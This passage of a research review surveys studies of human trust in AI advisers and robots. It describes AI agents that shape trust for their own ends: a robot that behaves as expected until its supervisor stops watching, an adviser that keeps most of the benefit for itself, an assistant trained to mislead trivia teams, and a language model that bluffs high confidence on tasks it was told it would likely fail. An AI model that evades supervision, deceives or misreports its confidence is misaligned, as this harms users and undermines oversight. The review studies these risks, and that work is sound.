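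In an experiment by Nail and Ruch (1992), participants answered 20 true-or-false trivia questions alongside a partner who was secretly working for the researchers, while a computer announced who was right. When the computer always declared the partner wrong, participants learned to give the opposite of the partner's answer. When it always declared the participants themselves wrong, they learned to reverse their own first answers. Reversing an answer that is always wrong gives the right one on a true-or-false question. Participants were probably making this sensible inference rather than rebelling, since they treated their own judgement the same way as the partner's.

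This kind of defiance makes sense only if the advice is wrong more than half the time, but Guo and colleagues' simulated person defies much better advice than that. When the robot is right 75 percent of the time, the person ends up defying it in 40 percent of cases and is right only 55 percent of the time.

People may also defy advice because they resent pressure, whether or not they think the advice is good. Psychologists call this reactance. Nail and colleagues describe a racetrack betting game in which Koestner and co-authors gave participants useful tips from experts. People with a strong wish to avoid influence tended to reject the tips, even after losing their previous bet, while people who preferred to act on considered goals tended to follow them. But participants could reject a tip without betting against it, so the result fits disuse as well as defiance. People seem to defy a source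 very rarely when they have no reason to oppose it. In Asch's experiments on group pressure, participants judged the length of lines after hearing a group give wrong answers. They had 984 chances to move away from the group's answer and did so once.

### Telling defiance from disuse

Experiments with machine advisers often can't distinguish defying advice from ignoring it, because the task has only two options. Li, Lu and Yin (2023), in *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to judge from a short profile whether someone earned more or less than $50,000 a year. A participant who rejected the AI's answer of "more" had to choose "less", whether they were ignoring the AI or opposing it.

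A better test would ask for the person's own answer first and then have the machine agree with it. Someone who ignores the machine would keep their answer, and someone who defies it would switch. A test can also separate the two when the decision is an amount. If a merchant plans to order 50 parts and the machine recommends 80, a final order of 50 suggests that the merchant ignored the advice, and an order of 30 suggests that the merchant defied it.

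### Trust after errors

There is better evidence that people rely less on a machine after seeing it fail. Dietvorst and colleagues called this algorithm aversion in 2015. According to a review by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, they later reduced the aversion by giving people some control over the algorithm's output. An adviser can offer this control without misleading anyone.

Ignoring an adviser can also prevent people from discovering that it is good. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe a model by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a decision maker learns whether a machine was right only after acting, for example by ordering a biopsy. A doctor who rejects a recommended biopsy doesn't find out whether the machine was right, so even a rational doctor may overrule a good machine indefinitely.

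In Guo and Yang's drone study, failures usually affected trust more than successes did. However, the trust model didn't fit the four participants classed as disbelievers, who hardly trusted the drones at all. The drones were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. With the gains used in the scout simulation, trust in a drone that is right 80 percent of the time should approach 0.67.

The model's predictions are especially optimistic for distrustful people. With the same gains and counts of $\alpha=20$ and $\beta=80$, one success raises trust from 0.20 to 0.27, while one failure lowers it only to 0.17. The model therefore predicts that distrustful people will quickly regain trust after good advice, which did not happen with the disbelievers. Its accuracy also depended on how often participants reported their trust in the drones. The average error was 0.059 when they reported it every two trials and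 0.085 when they reported it every 25.

Li and colleagues measured reliance and inferred trust from it, whereas Guo and Yang measured trust but not reliance. Li and colleagues had 245 participants each judge 20 profiles with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them. Participants learned after each decision whether they had been correct. The researchers then fitted a hidden Markov model, in which trust is an unseen state that changes from task to task and affects the chance that the person accepts the next recommendation. The best-fitting model had three states, which they named low, medium and high trust according to how often people in each state accepted the AI's answer. The "low trust" state could therefore include people who were simply confident in their own judgement.

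In this model, the effect of good advice depended on whether the person had accepted it. People in the low state who had rejected the AI's answer were 12 percentage points less likely to stay there if the answer proved right than if it proved wrong. Those who had accepted the answer were 19 points more likely to stay there if it proved right. People in the high state who had accepted good advice were more likely to stay there, as one would expect. Guo and Yang's rule gives the same credit for a success whether or not the person followed the advice, so it would miss these differences.

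The model predicted individual choices better than one in which people compared the expected points from accepting and rejecting advice. Its predictions got worse when Li and colleagues removed the effect of the last result on either trust or the decision itself. A recent success or failure therefore seems to influence reliance directly as well as through trust. A planner that lets experience affect reliance only through trust leaves out this direct effect.

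People don't always trust an AI more when it succeeds. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human adviser, who in some cases used an AI assistant to check for mistakes. Every final schedule was correct. People trusted the human adviser less after a mistake, even though it was corrected, but they didn't trust the AI more for catching it. The study measured attitudes and willingness to use the adviser again, not whether people followed the advice.

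### When a chatbot is always wrong

Language models present a different problem, because people may keep following one that has given them only bad advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 two-choice questions on topics such as physics, probability and logic. The students then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually the language model GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to defend. In the conditions discussed below, it defended the right answer in all of the first four conversations or the wrong answer in all four, and in the fifth it always disagreed with the student.

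The table shows how often students adopted the model's answer in the fifth round. "Unsure" students discussed a question they had answered with little confidence, and "confident" students discussed one they had answered correctly with about 95 percent confidence. In the last two rows, the model's advice was a single sentence without argument.

| Fifth round | Always right before | Always wrong before |
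|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the correct answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident, told the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident, not told | 38% | 48% |
| Confident, one-sentence advice, told | 25% | 6% |
| Confident, one-sentence advice, not told | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the correct answer after each round relied less on a model that had misled them, while those who didn't relied on it about as much as on a model that had always been right. Students without feedback were still somewhat sensitive to bad arguments. Among the confident ones, the model persuaded them in 81 percent of the earlier disagreements when it defended the right answer and 48 percent when it defended the wrong one. But resisting a bad argument didn't make them more suspicious of the next one.

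The unsure students' behavior doesn't fit well with either ignoring the model or defying it. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of these students would have changed their answer by chance, but 61 percent adopted the model's answer even after seeing it get four questions wrong. That share should have been close to 40 percent if they had ignored the model and close to zero if they had defied it.

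Conversation seems to explain part of this continued reliance. Among confident students who knew that the model had been wrong four times, 21 percent still gave in after a conversation, compared with 6 percent after a single sentence. Participants in Nail and Ruch's experiment did learn to oppose their partner, who likewise gave answers without arguing for them. Some of Jones and colleagues' students may still have been defying the model. Their persuasion results cover only questions where the student and the model disagreed, so a student who kept their own answer could have been ignoring the model or opposing it.

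Students who received feedback realised that the always-wrong model was unreliable, but not why. On a seven-point scale, they rated the explanation that it had made errors 5.7 on average, and the explanation that someone had instructed it to mislead them 5.9. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, people react to deliberately bad advice as they would to an honest mistake, which seems less unrealistic if people often can't tell the two apart.

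The final experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using participants from the general public. Overall, people ended up with the model's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent. A good record also helped the model more than it helped human advisers. In the last round, a model that had always been right persuaded people 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51 and 45 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants weren't told whether the adviser was human, but 94 percent of those who talked to the model correctly judged that it was an AI. Algorithm aversion is therefore not a general preference for human advice.

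### Agreeing with the adviser's reasons

Many personal questions have no agreed answer to check advice against, so people have to judge an adviser by other means. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people prefer an AI that shares their conclusions or one that shares their reasons in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. They measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire and showed them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser recommended the option that the person's values favoured but gave reasons based on a competing value. Another appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option. The third recommended the option that the person's values favoured and gave reasons based on those values.

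When people chose which adviser to ask, they picked the one that shared only their reasons 40 percent of the time. This was 8 percentage points more than for the adviser that shared both their reasons and their conclusion, and 10 more than for the one that shared only their conclusion. The preference weakened when Park and colleagues asked about using the same advisers for new tasks. People also became more reluctant to use any of them as the tasks gave the AI more control. They chose no adviser 12 percent of the time for a consultation and 38 percent of the time when the AI would act on their behalf.

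People in the study chose whom to ask, but Park and colleagues did not test whether they would follow the advice. People may also want to hear a good argument for the other side before making up their minds. Still, the result suggests that an adviser can become more attractive by appealing to a person's values without changing its recommendation. An adviser rewarded for being consulted would have an incentive to give reasons that appeal to those values, even if they weren't the reasons behind its recommendation. Models that represent advice only as an action to follow or refuse leave out this incentive.

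### Overriding recommendations at work

People at work often override algorithms, and distrust is not the only reason. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, studied merchants at a car-parts retailer who could override a data-driven tool. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the merchants overrode 71.24 percent of its recommendations, which reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. However, overrides increased profits on products whose sales were growing and reduced them on products in decline. A tool has little sales history for a new product, so the merchants may have had information that it lacked.

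Sun and co-authors found a similar mixture of reasons in the online retailer Alibaba's warehouses, where an algorithm recommends a box size for each order. Workers sometimes used a smaller box because the algorithm didn't account for whether items could be folded or compressed. At other times they used a larger one, perhaps because it was easier to pack. The researchers changed the recommended size for orders where the recommendation had more than a 50 percent chance of being overruled. According to Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, this reduced non-compliance by 19.3 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

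Whether the new recommendations were frank depends on why workers would have overruled the old ones. If a coat fits in a smaller box, recommending that box corrects the algorithm's mistake. If a larger box wastes cardboard but workers insist on using it, recommending it gives them the option they are most likely to accept. Non-compliance would fall in either case, so the fall doesn't show which one occurred. Shorter packing times show that the change was useful, but not that every new recommendation was the best box.

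Workers may also have goals that the algorithm leaves out. In one study reviewed by Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, doctors grouped similar tasks together, which saves mental effort but may reduce productivity in the long run. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet also cite the World Health Organization's estimate that only about half of patients with chronic illnesses keep to their treatment in the long term, so partial compliance also occurs with advice from humans. In all these cases, people seem to act on their own knowledge, habits or goals, which fits the disuse model better than defiance.

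### What a planner with one model would get wrong

The evidence supports disuse for experienced workers and for people who have seen an adviser fail. It supports continued reliance for people who are unsure of the answer or get no feedback, especially when the adviser can argue its case. It supports defiance when people learn that a source is nearly always wrong, and perhaps among people who dislike being influenced at all. A planner that applies one of these models to everyone can cause harm even if the model is right on average.

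Suppose a planner gives a merchant a series of recommendations, each between two options, and the merchant follows 29 percent of them, the rate implied by Kesavan and Kushwaha's study. If the planner treats this rate as a trust of 0.29 and assumes reverse psychology, it will expect inverting its advice to gain $(1-2\times0.29)\Delta$, or $0.42\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value between the right and wrong options. But if the merchant uses their own judgement when not following the advice, inverting it loses $0.29\Delta$ on average. Inverting the advice would help on average only if at least 41 percent of the refusals were defiance, and no study described here suggests a figure that high for workers.

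People's confidence can mislead a planner in the same way. In Jones and colleagues' study, some students got feedback from a model that had always been right. In the last round, 5 percent of the unsure students in this group rejected the model's answer, compared with 33 percent of the confident ones. A planner that ignored confidence would infer that the confident students distrusted the model, although both sets of students had seen the same perfect record.

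A planner that assumes people learn from its mistakes can be wrong in the other direction. With starting counts of $\alpha=\beta=50$, the scout simulation's rule predicts a compliance rate of 64 percent after four successes and 28 percent after four failures. For confident students who talked to the model and got feedback, the actual rates were close to this, at 67 and 21 percent, even though nobody fitted the rule to these data. Without feedback, the rates were 38 and 48 percent, so the rule greatly overstates how much reliance an adviser loses by misleading people. A planner that learned how people actually respond without feedback would have less reason to be frank.

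A model can match another at predicting average behavior and still predict individuals less well. One of the models that Li and colleagues tested used a fixed rule for how trust changes. It sometimes matched their own model in predicting the share of people who would accept the AI's answer, but it was significantly worse at predicting what each person would do. An adviser that learned each person's response separately would make fewer such mistakes. It could also identify the few people who defy advice and learn to mislead only them.

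## Trials of trust-modelling planners with people

Five groups of researchers have tested trust-modelling planners on real participants. Two of the planners shared the person's goal or tried to learn it, one pursued the shared task while avoiding the person's supervision, one had a different goal from the person, and one tried to do harm.

### Moving the safe objects first

Chen and colleagues call their model of the table-clearing robot a trust-POMDP, because its hidden state is the person's trust. To learn how trust changes, they showed people videos of the robot reaching for each object. Participants chose whether to step in, saw the outcome, and answered four questions about their trust. Trust rose when the robot succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or dropped slightly when the person stepped in. The more a person trusted the robot, the more trust they lost after a failure.

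The researchers also fitted a rule for when people let the robot continue. A person with trust $\theta$ believes that the robot will succeed with a given object with probability $b$, which depends on $\theta$ and on the object. If a success is worth $r_S$ and a failure $r_F$, the person lets the robot continue with probability

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-[b\,r_S+(1-b)\,r_F]}}.$$

The wine glass is worth 3 points if the robot succeeds and −9 if it fails, and raising $b$ from 0.6 to 0.9 increases this probability from 14 to 86 percent. A bottle is worth 1 or 0, and the same change increases the probability only from 65 to 71 percent, so the robot can still move bottles before people trust it. This rule fitted people's choices slightly better than one in which their beliefs never changed, though individuals varied a lot.

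Chen and colleagues then compared the trust-POMDP robot with one that ignored trust, in trials with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory with a real robot arm. Participants kept rating their trust, but the robot didn't receive the ratings and relied on its model. The trust-POMDP robot moved the bottles first, then the can of fish, then the glass. The robot that ignored trust started with the glass because it was worth the most.

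Teams with the trust-POMDP robot scored significantly higher both online and in the laboratory. Online, people stepped in 54 percent less often for the can and 31 percent less often for the glass. In the laboratory, they never stepped in for the can and stepped in 71 percent less often for the glass.

Reported trust followed a similar path with the trust-POMDP robot and the other robot. The researchers think this is partly because early successes affect trust more than later ones, so the few people who let the other robot move the glass at the start were especially impressed. The trust-POMDP robot did better because people already trusted it by the time it reached the glass, not because they ended up trusting it more.

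The robot changed people's trust to earn reward, but the evidence it gave them was accurate, since both robots succeeded every time. The trial also had no robot that followed a fixed order from safest to riskiest. Such a robot would have moved the objects in the same order without any model of trust, so the results don't show how much the trust model contributed.

### Failing on purpose, in simulation

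No participant met a robot that failed deliberately. Chen and colleagues studied deliberate failure only in simulation, with a robot that had a 90 percent chance of breaking the glass. If this robot tries the glass, the team's score changes by $0.1\times3-0.9\times9=-7.8$ points on average, while the team loses nothing if the person steps in.

If the robot can't fail on purpose, its best plan is to start with the glass, when people trust it least and are most likely to stop it. The researchers then allowed deliberate failures and cut the value of moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3. The best plan then starts with the can, as a test. If the person steps in, the robot infers that trust is low and soon goes for the glass. If the person lets it continue, it infers that trust is high and drops the bottles before reaching for the glass.

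Dropping all three bottles loses 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass. At the original value of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be 38 percentage points.

A robot that maximised trust instead of points would always start with the glass. If the person steps in, they never see the robot fail, so their trust in it doesn't fall. But when the person already trusts the robot, it usually breaks the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the robot that maximised points averaged −1.33 and the one that maximised trust averaged −1.67. The difference is small compared with the variation between runs, but it shows that more trust can mean worse results when the robot is unreliable.

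The robot arm couldn't speak, so it couldn't warn people about the glass instead of dropping bottles. Chen and colleagues also doubt that warnings are enough once people have seen a machine work well for a long time, citing Tesla drivers who take their hands off the wheel despite being told not to. The researchers did not compare a warning with a dropped bottle.

### Advice from a system with its own goal

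Azaria, Gal and colleagues, in *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, tested an adviser whose goal differed from the person's. Each of the 123 participants played a driver who chose one of four roads to work each day. Only the adviser had that day's travel times and fuel use. Its goal was to save fuel, while participants earned more for shorter trips and knew that the adviser had a different goal. After each day the game continued with a probability of 0.96, so it lasted about 25 days on average.

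The adviser recommended the road with the lowest value of

$$(1-w)\,c_{\text{driver}}+w\,c_{\text{adviser}},$$

where each cost is divided by its average. With $w=0$ the advice is frank, and with $w=1$ it ignores the driver. To choose $w$, the researchers simulated 10,000 drivers for each of 101 values and kept the one that saved the most fuel. The simulated driver treats "follow the advice" as a fifth option beside the four roads and tends to pick whatever has worked well. Recent days count most, so an outcome from ten days ago has a tenth of the weight of yesterday's. Of four models, this one best fitted the choices of 90 people in earlier rounds.

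The table includes a second planned adviser, which used a simpler model of a driver who usually picks the option with the best record.

| Adviser | $w$ | Fuel (litres) | Trip (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Frank | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 64% |
| Selfish | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31% |
| Planned with the fitted model | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 53% |
| Planned with the simpler model | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 71% |

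Compared with no advice, the selfish adviser saved little fuel because drivers stopped following its recommendations. The adviser planned with the fitted model saved more than three times as much. Its drivers followed about half of its recommendations, but their trips were no shorter than those of drivers without an adviser. Honest advice would have saved them about eight minutes a day. The adviser had information that could have helped both sides, but it kept almost all of the benefit.

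How the adviser and the drivers shared the benefit depended on the model of the driver. With the simpler model, the best weight was only 0.29. Drivers' trips were then as short as with frank advice, and the adviser still used less fuel than the selfish one. The simpler model probably led to more generous advice because its simulated drivers give up on an adviser as soon as another option has a better record. The adviser with the more accurate model learned how much of the benefit it could keep before real people stopped following its advice.

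On one day, the adviser recommended an 18-minute road that used 4.19 litres over a 43-minute road that would have used 3 litres. The next day it recommended a 31-minute road that used 1.6 litres. The driver followed both recommendations. The adviser wasn't tracking this driver's trust, although the sequence looks like doing someone a favour and then asking for one in return. It applied the same weight every day, and the recommendations differed because the roads did.

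In a second trial, 272 people set the power of a car's climate control over 25 rounds. They could see how hot it was, and their score was twice their comfort minus the power they used. The adviser was designed to save power. Without advice, people chose an average power level of 5.20 and scored 12.3. With the planned adviser, they chose 3.95 and scored 11.0. The adviser lowered their scores by about 10 percent even though they followed its exact recommendation only 35 percent of the time, possibly because many of them moved part of the way towards it.

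Azaria and colleagues also tried planners that looked ahead before each recommendation and took the person's history into account. In both trials, these planners saved less than the adviser with the fixed weight. For the climate task, the researchers had to simplify the model of the person to solve the planning problem. They suggest that a planner that relies heavily on a slightly wrong model can do worse than a rule that uses the model only to set one number. They also warn that adjusting the weight to each user's acceptance rate could make the user feel manipulated.

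### Behaving as expected until nobody is watching

People can also protect themselves by supervising a machine, but supervision takes time. In *Trust-Aware Planning*, Zahedi and Sreedharan (2023) studied a robot whose supervisor decides before each task whether to watch. The robot has an accurate map of the building, but the supervisor doesn't. The robot can take the route the supervisor expects, or a more efficient one that looks to the supervisor like a mistake.

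Their planner is an MDP with four levels of trust. Taking the expected route raises trust by one level. Taking the unexpected route lowers trust if the supervisor is watching, but raises it if the supervisor sees only that the robot finished the job. In the trial, people watched about 72 percent of the time at the lowest level of trust, 64 and 52 percent at the middle levels, and 23 percent at the highest. The planner's usual policy was to take the expected route at the two lower levels and the unexpected but more efficient route at the two higher levels.

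Zahedi and Sreedharan tested this policy with 79 students over ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images. They lost 200 points if the robot failed, and received 50 if they stopped it because it seemed to be doing something wrong. After every round, they answered four questions about their trust in the robot, and the answers determined its next task. In one group, the answers also determined which route it took. In the other groups, the robot always took the expected route, always took the more efficient one, or chose at random.

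By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with the random one and 0.39 with the one that always took the lower-cost route. Trust grew about as much with the robot that always took the expected route as with the trust-aware robot, but its total cost was 3,170, compared with 156 for the trust-aware robot.

One task accounts for most of this gap. At the highest level of trust, the robot always carried coffee between two rooms, which cost 500 by the expected route and 19 by the lower-cost one. In the other three tasks, the two routes cost 8 and 6, 12 and 6, and 17 and 8. For someone who gained one level of trust per round and then stayed at the top, the expected routes would cost 3,537 in total and the trust-aware policy 161. If the coffee task had cost 17 and 8 instead, the totals would be 156 and 84, so the policy would roughly halve the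 cost rather than cut it by about 95%.

The trust results have a weakness too. The researchers excluded everyone who watched the robot in three rounds or fewer, because they had seen too little of its behaviour. Judging from the reported statistics, only 52 of the 79 people remained. People who trust a robot watch it less, so the exclusions probably removed some of the most trusting participants. They also removed 8 of the 18 people whose robot always took the expected route, but only 6 of the 24 who had the trust-aware robot.

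The planner gains by getting its supervisor to stop watching. This did no harm in the trial because the more efficient route always worked, and Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's map is correct. They note that a robot that might be wrong should add a large penalty for failures that nobody is there to stop. But a robot with a wrong map and no such penalty would follow the same policy, and its supervisor would see only good behaviour until they stopped watching.

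Correcting the supervisor's map would have avoided the problem, because the supervisor would then have expected the robot to take the more efficient route. The general version of the planner can give such explanations at a penalty, but the robot in the trial could only choose between the two routes.

### Robots that learn what a person values

People may also distrust a robot because it weighs risks differently than they do. *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023) tested three versions of a robot that advises a soldier searching 40 sites. At each site, the participant saw the estimated chance of a threat and a recommendation to wait for an armoured robot or go in without it. Waiting took about 15 seconds, and meeting a threat without the armoured robot reduced health by 5 points.

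One version of the planner assumed that the person gave health and time the same weights as it did. Another inferred the person's weights from their choices and used them to predict trust and compliance, but still chose its actions using its own weights. The third inferred the person's weights and used them to choose its actions too. All three planned with the Beta trust model and a variant of the disuse model.

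The robot has to distinguish what people want from how much they trust it. Suppose it starts by assigning equal probability to a person being cautious or hasty. At a certain site, a cautious person acting alone would use the armoured robot 90 percent of the time and a hasty one 30 percent. Trust is 0.4, and the recommendation is to go in without the armoured robot. If the person uses the armoured robot anyway, the probability that they are cautious rises from 50 to 75 percent. If they go in without it, the probability that they are hasty rises only to 64 percent, because a cautious person might also have gone in out of trust. The robot therefore learns more about a person's values from a refusal than from agreement.

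In one experiment, 24 students completed a mission with each version. The robots started with no information about the students' values.

| | Assumes shared values | Learns values, keeps its own | Learns and adopts values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Agreements out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 38 | 40 | 31 |
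| Performance score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The differences in trust, agreement and workload were significant, but the differences in performance were not. In a separate account of this experiment, Bhat and colleagues suggest that participants had enough information to decide for themselves and made much the same choices whichever robot advised them. If so, agreement rose because the robot's recommendations became closer to what people would have done anyway. People trusted the third robot more, but the trial doesn't show that they relied on it more.

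The second version had its own goal and a model of the person's values and trust, but people trusted it hardly more than the version that learned nothing. In simulations, people lost trust in a robot with different values when threats were common, and this trial had threats at 23 of the 40 sites. Modelling trust was little help to a robot whose recommendations kept turning out badly by the person's own standards.

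In the other experiment, with 30 students, the robots started from an estimate of typical values based on earlier participants, who had mostly put health before time. Average trust was between 0.71 and 0.73 for all three versions, and people agreed with each version at about 36 of the 40 sites. Participants were less willing to rely on the version that adopted their values than on the one that learned nothing (3.7 versus 4.3 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suggest that adjusting to each participant made the robot less predictable. Most of the benefit in the first experiment may therefore have come from correcting a poor starting assumption, which a designer could also correct by asking people what they want.

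### An assistant built to do harm

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that planned to make its team fail. Twenty-five teams of three students each answered 25 trivia questions in person. In each round, the students answered alone, saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whose answer they trusted. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, then learned the correct answer.

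For the first 10 rounds, the assistant was right 75 percent of the time. In each of the last 15, it used a model of how the team's trust would change to decide whether to answer correctly. Like the enemy in Sobel's model, such an assistant can gain by telling the truth for a while to keep its credibility. The students didn't know that the assistant was hostile.

Thirteen teams faced an assistant whose trust model was a small neural network trained on data from human players. Their scores were significantly lower in the last 15 rounds than in the first 10 (p < 0.01). The other 12 teams faced an assistant that used a version of the Beta trust model. Their scores also fell, but the drop could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). The paper's abstract calls both attacks effective, which overstates the result for the Beta model.

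The assistant that used the neural network did more harm than the one that used the Beta model (p < 0.05). The neural network also predicted better how people would divide their points, while the Beta model's predictions were worse than assuming that everyone got an equal share. However, the assistant with the neural network minimised the team's score and planned five rounds ahead, whereas the other planned to the end of the game and had a different objective, which included a penalty based on its ratio of right to wrong answers. The better trust model may therefore not explain all of the difference in harm.

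The trial also lacked a group whose assistant stayed honest for all 25 rounds, and one whose assistant made the same number of errors at random. Harder questions don't seem to explain the lower scores, since teams chose hard questions 47 percent of the time before the attack and 49 percent during it. But any assistant that becomes less accurate will lower the score of a team that listens to it. The results show that people didn't protect themselves quickly enough, but not how much of the harm came from the planning.

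The teams that faced the neural network did come to distrust the assistant, giving its answers steadily fewer points over the 15 rounds. Musaffar and colleagues conclude that this came too late to prevent significant harm. The teams also didn't learn to give more points to their best player, so they gained less from their distrust than they could have. They gave the assistant more points on hard questions, where people are least able to notice a wrong answer.

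The researchers later gave the records of these games to four language models available in early 2025 and asked them to divide the points. Unlike the students, the models were warned that a teammate might be giving wrong answers on purpose, but their scores still fell significantly during the attack. The two models trained to reason step by step had the largest fall, partly because they had scored highest before the attack. The assistant's answers came from the human games, so it was not adapting to the models.

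### Influence, disclosure and feedback

All the planners that deliberately influenced real people's trust raised or preserved it. The table-clearing robot started with safe objects, the supervised robot took the expected route, and the hostile assistant gave some correct answers. Azaria and colleagues' adviser similarly accepted some extra fuel use to keep drivers listening to its advice. None of the five trials tested deliberate failure or inverted advice, the two most striking predictions from the simulations.

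These trials also give little evidence on whether disclosure protects people. The drivers knew that their adviser had another goal, yet they still followed about half of the advice from an adviser that left them no better off. Because all the drivers knew this, the trial can't show whether they would have followed more advice without the warning. Participants in the value-learning experiments didn't know which version of the robot they had. No trial compared people who knew that a planner was modelling their trust with people who didn't.

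Zahedi and Sreedharan's planner depends on honest trust ratings, and people have less reason to give them once they know what the ratings are for. In the trial, a supervisor who understood the policy could have kept the robot on the expected route by always reporting low trust.

All of these games were short, from 5 objects to 40 sites per mission, and participants usually saw the result of each step immediately. Musaffar and colleagues acknowledge that their assistant's model suits tasks with immediate and clear feedback. Delayed feedback would make it harder for people to notice bad advice. In Jones and colleagues' study, students who got no feedback kept following a chatbot that was always wrong. Delayed feedback could also make planning harder for a hostile adviser, because its model predicts trust from errors that people have seen.

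The effect of months of use is also unclear. Azaria and colleagues expect a longer relationship to make their adviser more generous, because users judge its advice by results and it would have more to lose if they stopped listening. Oberman's model predicts the opposite for an adviser that can build reliance through the style of its messages. Which prediction is right depends on whether long-term users still judge an adviser by results or follow it out of habit, and a game of 25 rounds is too short to find out.

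## Language models in the adviser's role

The planners in those trials used an explicit model of how people would respond. A language model usually has no such component, but it can face the same incentives in two ways. Someone can give it a goal that depends on people using it and leave it to work out how they will respond. Or, as described earlier, its developer can train it on people's approval.

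### An agent paid for being used

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task. A completed task is worth 1. The user can do the task herself, which always succeeds but takes effort worth 0.5, or pay the agent 0.1 and risk failure. The agent privately learns whether the task is easy (the agent succeeds 85 percent of the time) or hard (15 percent), then reports high or low confidence.

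Delegating is worth 0.75 to the user on average if the task is easy and 0.05 if it is hard, compared with 0.5 for doing it herself. She therefore wants to delegate only easy tasks, but the agent gets its fee even when it fails.

The user does not know whether the agent is honest or strategic, or how able it is. An honest agent always reports what it knows, while a strategic one reports whatever earns the most. 80 percent of an able agent's tasks are easy, compared with 20 percent for a less able one. The user finds out whether the agent can do a task only if she delegates it. The game has two rounds, and the agent gives weight $\delta$ to the first fee and $1-\delta$ to the second.

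Honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this game. If the user believed that every agent was reporting honestly, she would take high confidence to mean an easy task and put any failure down to bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose no trust if it failed. Strategic agents would therefore bluff, and the user's belief would be wrong.

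How often they bluff depends on what a failure does to their reputation. If the user would delegate again even after a failure, bluffing carries no risk and a strategic agent does it every time. If one failure would end her trust, the agent has to compare the fee it gains now with the one it may lose later. A bluff on a hard task earns the first fee for certain and loses the second 85 percent of the time, so it pays whenever

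$$\delta>0.85\,(1-\delta),$$

or when $\delta$ is above about 0.46. A more patient agent bluffs on only some of its hard tasks. It can't stop completely, because the user would then forgive every failure and bluffing would again be free. Below the threshold, extra patience doesn't reduce the bluffing any further, since the rate depends only on what the user believes about the agent.

### When hiding an easy task pays

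A strategic agent can also gain by reporting low confidence in a task that it expects to do well, but only if the user takes low confidence as a better sign than high confidence. Honest agents always report high confidence in easy tasks, so the user will interpret reports this way only if they think that most agents are strategic.

Suppose the user thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the agent is honest and a 70 percent chance that it is able, and $\delta$ is 0.25. In one equilibrium, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on about 58 percent of hard ones. The user can then expect success 61 percent of the time after a low report and 53 percent after a high one. Delegating is worthwhile when the chance of success is above 60 percent, so she delegates only when the agent reports low confidence.

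The strategic agent gets the easy tasks this way. By claiming high confidence on a hard task, it gets turned down, so nobody sees it fail. The cautious experts described earlier similarly avoid risks that could spoil their record.

### How often the model bluffed

Arghal and colleagues then put gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025, in the agent's position and told it the true chance of success for each task. They collected about 4,000 reports across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weight $\delta$. The model claimed high confidence in 98 percent of the easy tasks, but also in 56 percent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

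The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that it should maximise its payoff, and that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The experiment therefore shows how the model behaves when its assigned role rewards bluffing, which may differ from how it behaves in ordinary use. A formula simulated the user, so no person read the reports.

The 56 percent figure depends on the prompt, which required the model to write down the payoff it expected from each report in both rounds before choosing one. With four other versions of the prompt, the model bluffed on 62 to 86 percent of hard tasks.

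The table compares the model's bluffing with the equilibrium, for users whose initial trust is high enough to delegate.

| Share of hard tasks reported with high confidence | $\delta=0.05$ | $\delta=0.25$ | $\delta=0.45$ | $\delta=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust survives a failure, equilibrium | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust survives a failure, model | 55% | 64% | 58% | 75% |
| A failure ends trust, equilibrium | 57% | 57% | 57% | 100% |
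| A failure ends trust, model | 57% | 59% | 53% | 69% |

The model bluffed more once the first fee mattered enough, as the theory predicts when one failure would end the user's trust. But it followed the same pattern when its reputation was safe and it should have bluffed every time. This fits its written estimates, which gave high confidence an average 68 percent chance of winning the task when the user was certain to delegate. In cases where the second fee was also certain, the model expected to earn less than half of that fee.

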